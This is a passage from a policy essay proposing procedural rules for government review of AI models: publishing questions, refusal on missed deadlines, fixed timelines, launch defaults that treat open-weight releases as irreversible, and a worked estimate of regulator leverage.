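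Publishing a regulator's questions helps later applicants more than the company under review, whose model may be out of date before anyone reads them. Later applicants can prepare, which shortens their reviews, and outsiders can check whether officials asked for something impossible or reopened a settled point. Questions about hacking or biological weapons could help an attacker, so the regulator could publish those some months later without the technical details, as long as it still showed what kind of evidence it had wanted.

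Automatic refusal when a company misses a deadline gives it a decision to challenge, as the NRC's denial of the Aurora application did. It also stops the company from keeping a weak application open indefinitely. But an official could force a refusal by asking for something nobody can supply, so someone outside the review team should decide whether the company could reasonably have answered. That appeal would have to take days or weeks, not the more than six years that Pioneer's two lawsuits took. The rule has no effect in a voluntary review, where the regulator has no application to refuse.

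The three rules work better together than separately. One possible version for AI would allow 30 days for the review and require officials to send all their questions by day 10. After that, they could ask something new only if an answer or a test raised it. They could stop the clock once, for up to 14 days. If the company had not answered by the end of the stop, officials would have to refuse the application with written reasons. Otherwise they would decide by day 44, and they would publish their questions three months later.

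Such a scheme also needs a default for when officials miss their own deadline. Letting the company launch is tolerable if the model runs on the company's servers and officials can still order it shut off. It is too risky if the company plans to publish the model's weights, because the release could not be undone. Those models should wait for a decision, and the company should be able to demand one from a more senior official within a few days.

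A regulator bound by these rules would still have leverage. Suppose it could threaten only the 14-day stop. A company that lost $10 million a day and put p at 0.9 would expect to lose $126 million by refusing, about three times the $40 million cost of agreeing. With a p of 0.02, a voluntary reviewer would have to threaten a 200-day delay for the company's expected loss to reach $40 million.
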